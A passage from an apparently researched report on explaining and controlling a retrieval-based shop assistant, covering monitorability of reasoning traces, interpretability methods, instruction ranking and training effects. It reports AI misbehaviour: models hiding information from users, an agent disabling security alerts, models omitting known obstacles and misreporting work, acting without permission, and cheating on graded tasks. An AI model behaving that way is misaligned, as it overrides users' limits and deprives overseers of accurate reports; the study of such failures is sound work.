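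Simulatability also can't show where an answer came from. The explanation "The limit is 30 days from delivery" would help the observer just as much whether the model took that rule from the current policy, the forum post or its weights.

#### When the observers are people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth ran a similar test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

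The accuracy gain is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, so it may be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and did harm when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

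Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did. In Hong and Roth's tests, average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how much a customer would learn from the same explanations. The rise in confidence is a separate problem because it was much larger than any gain in accuracy.

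### What traces reveal about behaviour

OpenAI asks a more limited question about traces, which is whether someone who reads one can detect a particular fact about the model's behaviour. It calls this monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer.
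- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
- **Outcome:** the answer has a property that researchers can check, such as cheating on a programming task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The monitor, usually another language model, did substantially better in almost every setting when it had the trace than when it had only the monitored model's actions and final answers. Longer traces also tended to reveal more. Some of the weakest results came from a test of whether traces show that a model is telling users what they want to hear, which is a likely failure for an assistant that deals with annoyed customers.

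OpenAI also questioned the models afterwards, for example about whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped, but the monitor learned less from the replies alone than from the traces the models wrote while preparing them. OpenAI concludes that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". These preliminary results suggest that the engineer who asks "Why 14 days?" receives a reply that is less informative than the trace behind it.

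In April 2026, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI corrected a flaw in the intervention tests. These tests run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and use only questions where the hint seems to have had an effect. But even if a hint does nothing, the target behaviour will be more common with it about half the time by chance. The monitor is then penalised for not finding traces of an effect that didn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to select questions and the rest to score the monitor. Using this method, the researchers found that an apparent decline in monitorability during one training run was noise.

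Guan and colleagues say they care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, because complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. This is reasonable for a company that wants to detect cheating and knows what to look for, but less helpful to the shop's engineers, who may not know which of many possible causes to test. The engineers also can't run the same checks on a rented model, because OpenAI gives them only summaries of the raw traces.

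### Whether standard tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't work for self-explanations. Most of these tests check how the output responds when the input is changed. According to the paper, they depend on three assumptions that language models violate.

1. Two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. But even a single model can give different answers and explanations from one run to the next.
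2. A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the reason under test.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from its weights, and text with words missing may be so odd that the model refuses to answer.

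Earlier studies partly address these problems. Repeated runs deal with much of the first. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the randomness of Qwen3-32B's answers limited its NSG to 77.8%, but it scored 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Their use of real records avoids unnatural text, and changing two features at once doesn't require the features to act independently. For the second problem, engineers can add a control, such as removing a comma. If that changes the return period as often as removing the old policy does, the effect of removing the policy means little.

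The third problem is harder to solve. The assistant may say that it relied on the returns policy, but still answer "30 days" when the policy is removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a tester could count this as evidence against the explanation. But the model may have used the policy the first time and its weights the second, as in removal tests of citations.

The paper also argues that models may be unable to report on their own reasoning at all, because they produce explanations by the same process as answers and have no access to information about that process. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim.

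Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions. This proposal still requires a test of faithfulness, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) draws the more practical conclusion that researchers who use reasoning traces as evidence should test whether those traces reflect what the model relied on, and report the result.

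A self-explanation is most useful to the shop as a suggestion about what to test. If the assistant says it answered "14 days" because of the old policy, the engineers can remove that policy, ask the question 50 times and count how often the answer changes.

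## Explanations from inside the model

When an assistant tells a customer "You have 14 days", any explanation or reasoning trace it writes can leave out what determined the answer. Engineers who have the model's weights can instead examine the billions of unlabeled numbers that the network computed to produce that answer.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, for instance from the "14" in a returns policy to the place where the model is about to write a number. Other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), consist of neurons and process each token separately. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. The activation determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the totals that later layers take as input.

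Anthropic (2023) concluded that many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes a model's activations hard to read directly. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore trained a second network to convert the activations into features. A feature is a learned unit that is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. People or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

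The labels researchers give features can be more specific than what the features respond to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026), a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, and different teams got different features from the same model.

### How an attribution graph explains one answer

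In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for linking features to explain a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The researchers first build a more readable version of the model, which they call a replacement model. They train a network of up to 30 million features to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. For layer $\ell$, the features and the reconstructed output are

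$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the original model's internal state at that layer, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the gap between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the real output, and penalises the network for using many features at once.

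For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original predicted the right token but with less than 80% confidence. When studying one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the two models, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and a matching output doesn't prove that the two models reach it in the same way.

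Next, the researchers measure how much each feature directly affects each later one. The effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a feature for "the policy gives 14 days" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for "say 14", while a feature for "shop returns" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5. They contribute 6 and 1. The contributions add up in this simple way only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed.

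Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so software prunes the graph. It typically removes 90% of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain. A researcher then groups related features by hand and names each group.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

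Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. The procedure fixes the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, where the procedure doesn't guarantee a match.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the graph shows two calculations running in parallel.

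One calculation estimates the sum of 36 and 59. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". The other calculation uses only the last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a 6 and a 9, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95.

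The researchers also asked the model for the sum in ordinary words, and then how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught at school. But the graph for this version of the question contained the same estimating and last-digit features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a different process.

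The model's explanation is unfaithful, but it would do well in a test of simulatability, because an observer using it could predict the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the label describes what the feature does, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

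### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic estimated at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand one graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. By comparison, a shop's assistant may receive 16,000 tokens of retrieved text with a single question.

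A more basic gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when the model had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial step changed where the model directed its attention, and the graph couldn't show that step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

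*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence between the model's own neurons, without a replacement model. It reports that neurons describe the computation about as sparsely as one common kind of learned feature does. Using neurons avoids training millions of features and the risk that the replacement works differently from the original, but it is useful only if people can understand what the neurons do.

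### Whether people can understand single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that they mostly can. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. The essay now describes that neuron as a detector of V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it.

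A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of functions to the gradual growth of a single function, as in a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

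In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's new result for the older model, GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

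The number of jobs a neuron appears to have can depend on whether it is judged by what activates it or by what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs by the first standard but only one by the second. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the second standard in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

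According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single meaning.

A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts its behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they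 considered repairable.

Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. That would leave far fewer neurons to explain. But the 92.2% figure comes from one model and excludes a block of neurons that is always on. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that including this block raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

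The same post tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. For the eight words "You can return a laptop within 30 days", that comes to more than two million activations. Far fewer may matter for the choice between "30" and "14", but an investigator would still have to identify them.

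A combination of neurons may have no clear label even if each neuron in it does. Nanda worries that a harmless neuron could do something quite different when it is active together with another. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An engineer who looks for the neuron that stores the shop's 30-day limit will therefore probably find a large group of neurons for returns, shops and time limits. Goodfire itself has described concepts that form shapes across many activations, such as a loop for the days of the week, which nobody could see by looking at one neuron.

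Together, the late-2026 studies provide good evidence that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers thought in 2023, but weaker evidence that anyone can now fully explain a model's answer.

### What this could add to a cited answer

If the model would have answered "30 days" without the returns policy, removal tests attribute almost no influence to the policy, even if the model did read the figure there. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it describes the run that produced the answer, with the policy included. A strong path from the "30" in the policy to the "30" in the answer would suggest that the model used the document. A path from "laptop" and "return" through general features about shops would suggest that it answered from memory. Both paths could be active, like the two routes from Dallas to Austin.

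Because the original method holds attention fixed, its graph could show that the figure came from the current policy, but not why the model attended to that policy instead of the old one. To find out, the engineers would need something like Kamath and colleagues' extension.

Internal evidence could also show whether the model chose its source before it wrote the claim, even if the citation marker comes afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the final word were often active before it began the line. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. A model might likewise choose a source before writing a sentence, but the study didn't examine citations.

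If the only question is whether an answer came from the model's memory or from a document, a trained probe like the one Brink and colleagues built is probably more practical than a full graph. The probe needs labelled examples, but nobody has to trace each answer by hand. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

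The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google citation services compared earlier don't return activations, features or graphs to the shop or its customers. A shop that rents its model can't compute them either, because it doesn't have the weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the neuron methods work on companies' unpublished model designs.

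The available tools are for research on open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test them by changing features. It requires features that someone has already trained for the model being studied. Neuronpedia, a public website, has features for versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other open models. A shop that runs one of these models itself could have an engineer spend an afternoon investigating a disputed answer, preferably one with a short context.

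## Controlling what the assistant says and which sources it uses

Suppose the shop extends its return period for laptops from 30 days to 45 and replaces the policy page. The staff want the assistant to give the new limit and cite the new page. They can rewrite the system prompt, clean up the document collection or restrict what the assistant may write. If they have the model's weights, they can also change the model itself. Any of these changes can fail, and some can make previously correct answers wrong.

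### How to measure control

Liu and Xu argue that human control requires interventions that work. A doctor who disputes an automated diagnosis isn't in control if the software blocks the correction. For the shop, a test of control needs to measure how much more often the assistant does what the staff intended, how much else changed, and how much of the effect lasts through a long conversation.

$$\text{effect}=p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}\qquad \text{unwanted change}=u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{rerun}}\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{p_{\text{late}}-p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}$$

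Here *p* is the share of laptop questions that the assistant answers with "45 days", measured before the update, after it, and late in a conversation. The share of other answers that change after the update is $u_{\text{new}}$. Some would change anyway because the software picks tokens partly by chance, so the engineers also rerun the old setup and subtract the share that change in that rerun, $u_{\text{rerun}}$.

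Suppose they get these results:

| Test | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop questions answered "45 days", first message | 4 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| The same questions after 20 messages about other things | 4 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Answers about phones, warranties and postage that differ from the originals | 6 of 300 | 18 of 300 |

The effect is 88% − 2%, or 86 percentage points. The unwanted change is 6% − 2%, or 4 points. Retention is (75 − 2) / (88 − 2), so about 85% of the effect remains after 20 messages. With samples this small, the unwanted change could plausibly be from 1 to 7 points, so the engineers should read the 18 changed answers before deciding whether the update did any harm.

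A test that counts only the intended behaviour can miss serious damage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. It would still have passed a test that counted only Slack messages.

Nobody can test every situation, so all such figures are proxies. Starting from real conversations can make them more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations from its products, removes identifying details and has different models continue each one from the same point. The shop could do the same with its December logs to compare the old and new setups.

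An assistant's ability to follow instructions needs to be tested separately in long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared giving models all their instructions at once with spreading the same instructions over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, mostly because the models became less consistent. Those models are now old. In TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change*, a reporter asked a current model to plan a week of dinners under several constraints, then asked it to make Wednesday's dinner portable and cold. The model kept the plan to use chicken left over from Monday, although the reporter hadn't repeated it. This is encouraging, but one conversation isn't enough to estimate how often the model retains earlier details.

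### Instructions ranked by who gave them

The easiest way to change what the assistant says is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "The return period for laptops is 45 days." A customer may write something that conflicts with that line. To handle such conflicts, markers in the context show which text came from the shop and which from the customer, and the model is trained to give the two different authority. This can fail, because the model has only learned the ranking and ordinary software doesn't enforce it.

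OpenAI publishes the ranking it wants in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. The shop is a developer in this scheme.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, gives more of the detail:

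- Only the Spec itself can issue root-level instructions, which have the highest authority.
- Users can explicitly override principles at the user level.
- Guidelines are weaker defaults, which the context can override even if nobody mentions them.
- Between two instructions with the same authority, the later one replaces the earlier one.

If a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with them first, and order the cake if they explicitly cancel the earlier rule. thezvi would like people to be able to set rules for themselves that are harder to cancel.

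Under this ranking, the assistant should give a shorter answer if a customer asks for one, but it shouldn't promise 90 days because a customer writes "assume I have 90 days". If the shop's system prompt still contains an old line about 30 days above the new one, the assistant should follow the new line under the rule about later instructions, but deleting the old line is safer than relying on the model to apply that rule.

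Retrieved text complicates the ranking of instructions, because a page in the search results can contain wording that the model treats as an instruction even though neither the shop nor the customer wrote it. The revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk.

Under the Spec, models should also follow what people mean rather than only their literal words, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. This should help when the prompt mentions "laptops" and a customer asks about a notebook computer. But the effect of an instruction then depends on how the model interprets it, and the agent that disabled the security alerts had interpreted its instruction too broadly.

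OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. TechRadar reports OpenAI's own figures for instruction-following in general, in which GPT-6.2 succeeds on 78.1% of especially difficult prompts and GPT-6 on 62.5%. GPT-6.2 therefore fails about two-fifths less often, but still fails on more than one prompt in five. A single line about laptops is much easier to follow than those prompts, so the shop should expect a higher success rate and measure it.

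Instructions can also stop working as intended when the model changes. GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers with lists and tables, while GPT-6.2 Astra is brief by default. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI therefore advises developers to revisit lines such as "be concise" when they switch. A line that kept the old model's answers to a useful length might make the new one leave out the condition that the laptop must be undamaged. The shop should rerun all its tests after a model update, including those for instructions it hasn't changed.

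### Editing and restricting the collection

A line in the system prompt works for one return period, but not for thousands of product facts. For those, the shop has to control the documents the assistant searches. It can delete the old policy, remove the forum from the index, or restrict each search to official pages with a current date. If ordinary code applies the restriction before the search results reach the model, forum posts don't enter its context. This is more reliable than asking the model to ignore posts already in its context, which may still affect what it writes.

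Deleting a page only helps if no other source repeats its content. The 30-day limit may still appear in a PDF for business customers, an FAQ page and the order confirmation template. The engineers can search the index for "30 days", but they will miss "a month" and "four weeks". A restriction can also be too strict. If the shop allows only pages tagged "returns", the assistant may lose the page on Christmas extensions because someone tagged it "seasonal".

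To choose the right edit, staff need to know whether the search failed to find the new policy or the model failed to use it. In *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people about this. Four were language model researchers, and the rest were specialists in other fields who often used such models. Participants struggled to tell the two failures apart. Six of seven specialists had no clear idea how a retrieval system finds its material, and all six thought knowing would increase their trust in its answers.

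RAGTrace is an interactive program for people who build or tune retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. It first shows an overview of performance based on six measures of retrieval and generation. Users can then examine individual cases to check whether the retrieved passages were relevant or redundant, trace parts of an answer to possible sources, and follow an error from retrieval into the generated answer. They can then change how the system retrieves material and rerun the evaluation.

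The shop's staff might see that five of the 20 retrieved passages repeat the old policy and none contains the new one. They would then fix the index instead of rewriting the prompt. Cheng and colleagues support the tool with case studies and expert evaluations, which are reasonable evidence that it helps people find faults. The shop would still need its own before-and-after test to know whether a change to the search produces "45 days". The links RAGTrace draws between passages and answers also can't replace the removal tests that measure influence.

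### When the answer follows the new document

Even if the new policy reaches the model, the weights may still favour 30 days. A rough model of the contest uses odds. Suppose that without any documents the model is 20 times as likely to write "30" as "45". Suppose also that reading the new policy multiplies the odds of "45" by 200. Considering only those two answers, the odds become

$$\frac{P(45)}{P(30)}=\frac{1}{20}\times 200=10$$

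so the assistant answers "45" about 91% of the time. If a forum post with the old limit is in the context as well and divides the odds by 20, they fall to 1 to 2, and the assistant is right only a third of the time.

Now suppose the shop is a famous chain whose 30-day limit appears all over the web, so the model starts out 1,000 times as likely to write "30". The same policy page then gives odds of 1 to 5, and the model follows its weights instead of the page in five cases out of six. These numbers are invented, and real influences don't combine so neatly, but *ContextCite* relies on a similar approximation when it adds up the effects of sources.

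In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had changed the answer. The models abandoned their own correct answer for the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so more often when they had given their original answer a lower probability, and less often when the false value was far from the truth.

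In the value-swap test by Abbas and colleagues, small open models also seldom answered from memory when every passage contradicted it. The two studies used different models, questions and edits, so they can't be combined into one rate for how often models follow documents over memory. Both suggest, though, that when a small shop changes a policy from 30 days to 45, a model will usually follow a clear policy page, because the new figure is plausible and the model is unlikely to have learned much about the shop. It would probably follow an error such as "450 days" less often.

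Whether a document should override the model's prior knowledge depends on the document. *ClashEval* counts accepting a false drug dose from a document as a failure, but the shop wants its assistant to accept the new policy just as readily. An assistant that always follows its context will also follow the forum post. The shop therefore needs a second test, with a wrong limit on a low-authority page, to see whether the assistant still follows the policy.

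The engineers can run a similar experiment to find out why the 24 laptop questions still didn't get "45 days" after the update. They put only the new policy in the context and ask each question again several times. Suppose 18 of the questions now get the right answer. The search or competing texts caused those failures, so editing the collection should help. For the other six, the model had the right page and no competing text, so the likely causes are its weights, a line in the system prompt or a misreading. If adding "Use the limit in the supplied policy, even if you expect a different one" fixes those six, the shop doesn't need to identify the cause.

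### Answering only from the sources, or not at all

The shop may prefer that the assistant give no answer rather than answer from memory. It can put this in the prompt: "Answer only from the supplied pages. If they don't contain the answer, refer the customer to staff." Software can also skip the call to the model when the search finds nothing relevant, or check each finished claim against the passages and withhold any they don't support. The prompt works only if the model detects that the pages lack the answer. The check on finished claims depends on a judge, which can wrongly accept or reject a claim.

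Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 claims, 900 of them with support in the policy pages, and the shop checks them with either the most lenient or the strictest judge from the study by Goo and colleagues. At the error rates in that study, the results would be:

| Check | Supported claims shown | Unsupported claims shown | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 810 | 46 | 5.4% |
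| Strict judge | 225 | 3 | 1.3% |

The strict judge removes nearly all the bad claims but also three-quarters of the good ones. Few shops would accept that for questions about returns, though a hospital might accept it for questions about drug doses.

A rule of this kind also requires the assistant to report what it couldn't find, and newer models aren't always better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a page on what the company calls "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the card's overall result that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

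In two tests, a new version of the model had lost some of its earlier behaviour. In one example from Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing, and a model fails the test if it doesn't say so. OpenAI reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This is good evidence that instructions can restore some lost behaviour. A shop that builds an assistant on the same model doesn't get Codex's instructions, so it would have to write and test its own.

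In the shop example, the missing file corresponds to a policy page that fails to load. The engineers can test this case by blocking the page, asking 50 questions about laptop returns, and counting how many answers mention that the policy was unavailable. A model fails if it confidently replies "30 days", or if it happens to reply "45 days" without mentioning the problem.

### Constraining the output

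Companies often need an answer in a fixed form that other software can read, such as a number of days and the ID of a page. They can ask for the form in the prompt, or they can enforce it. To enforce it, software works out after each token which tokens could come next without breaking the form. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

$$P'(t)=\frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s\in A}P(s)}\quad\text{for } t\in A,\qquad P'(t)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

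where *A* is the set of allowed tokens. Suppose the field for the return period accepts only 14, 30 or 45, and the model gives "45" a probability of 0.54, "30" a probability of 0.36, and other words the remaining 0.10. The software blocks the other words, and the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40. The output now always has the right form, and two customers in five still get the wrong limit.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six systems for enforcing such forms, using about 10,000 real specifications. The best system handled about twice as many as the worst. Enforcing the form also improved accuracy on other tasks by up to 4%, which is some evidence that strict formats don't make models reason badly. The gain is small, though, and the benchmark didn't test whether answers follow a company's documents.

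A badly designed form can itself cause errors. If the field accepts only the three numbers, a model that hasn't found the policy must still choose one. The shop should add "not found" as an allowed value, then check that the model uses it.

The more powerful approach is to let the model write less. The form could ask it only for the product type and purchase date. Ordinary code would then look up the limit in the shop's database and insert "45 days" and the link. The model can still mistake a tablet for a laptop, but it can't write the wrong limit for a laptop. When the policy changes again, someone edits one database entry. However, this only works for questions the shop has foreseen, and the form won't cover a customer whose laptop arrived late, as a gift, with the box open.

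### Further training

A shop that runs an open model could instead train it on several hundred questions and answers about the 45-day limit. Training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other topics, so it may change unrelated answers or fail to correct some answers about the limit.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes cases in which training a model on a narrow task changed its behavior more broadly. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and its output became harmful in general, including recommendations of violence and theft as ways to make money. In related work, after a model was trained on 19th-century names for birds, its answers reflected 19th-century views about women.

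Qi and colleagues found nearly the opposite in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It then cheated on other graded tasks, but still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that such a task would be graded and making the grader visible.

Training an assistant to behave well may have equally narrow effects. A company could then see excellent results on questions that resemble its training examples and little change on other questions.

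After training on the laptop return limit, the assistant might also answer "45 days" for phones. Or it might answer "What is the return period for laptops?" correctly but get the limit wrong when it comes up halfway through a complaint about a broken screen. The test questions should therefore include situations that were absent from the training examples. The shop also can't trace a limit learned in training to a source page, and it has to retrain the model whenever the policy changes. Training makes more sense for lasting habits, such as preferring an official policy to a forum post.

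Improving one of an assistant's behaviours can weaken another. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, according to *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. A test of persistence alone would have favoured the release.

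### Steering the activations

Engineers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it writes. To find the pattern, they record the activations on texts that show some behaviour and on similar texts that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}},\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

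Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a direction with an imaginary three-neuron model whose average activations for the concept "cat" are (0.8, 0, 0.35), measured from zero. If the current activations are (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, steering changes them to (0.6, 0.1, 0.675). Later layers then work from activations that are closer to those for "cat".

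Simple steering can be useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, in which researchers steered the model against recognising that it was being tested. This simple method worked better than more complex ones, but the example doesn't show whether steering works better than a well-written instruction.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared prompting, further training and steering as ways to bring a chosen concept into the replies of two small Gemma 2 models. A judge model scored each reply on whether it contained the concept, still answered the request and was fluent, and a zero on any of the three made the total score zero. Prompting did better than every steering method tested, and further training came second. The result may not hold for much larger models or for behaviour that a prompt can't easily describe.

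Steering also suits the shop's problem poorly. A steering direction can make a model more cautious or more formal, but the shop needs the model to give the 45-day limit for laptops and take it from a specific page. Steering strong enough to make the model output "45" for laptops could easily make it output "45" for phones too. A shop that rents its model also usually can't access the activations, while anyone who can edit the system prompt can add the new limit and run the 500 test questions the same afternoon.

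## What audits of deployed assistants found

Outside researchers audit Google Search and ChatGPT by sending in questions, saving the answers and reading the cited pages. They can measure whether an answer is true and whether its sources support it. They can't measure whether the sources influenced the answer, because they can't remove a page from the assistant's context and ask the question again, as a shop's engineers can with their own assistant.

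### Google's AI Overviews

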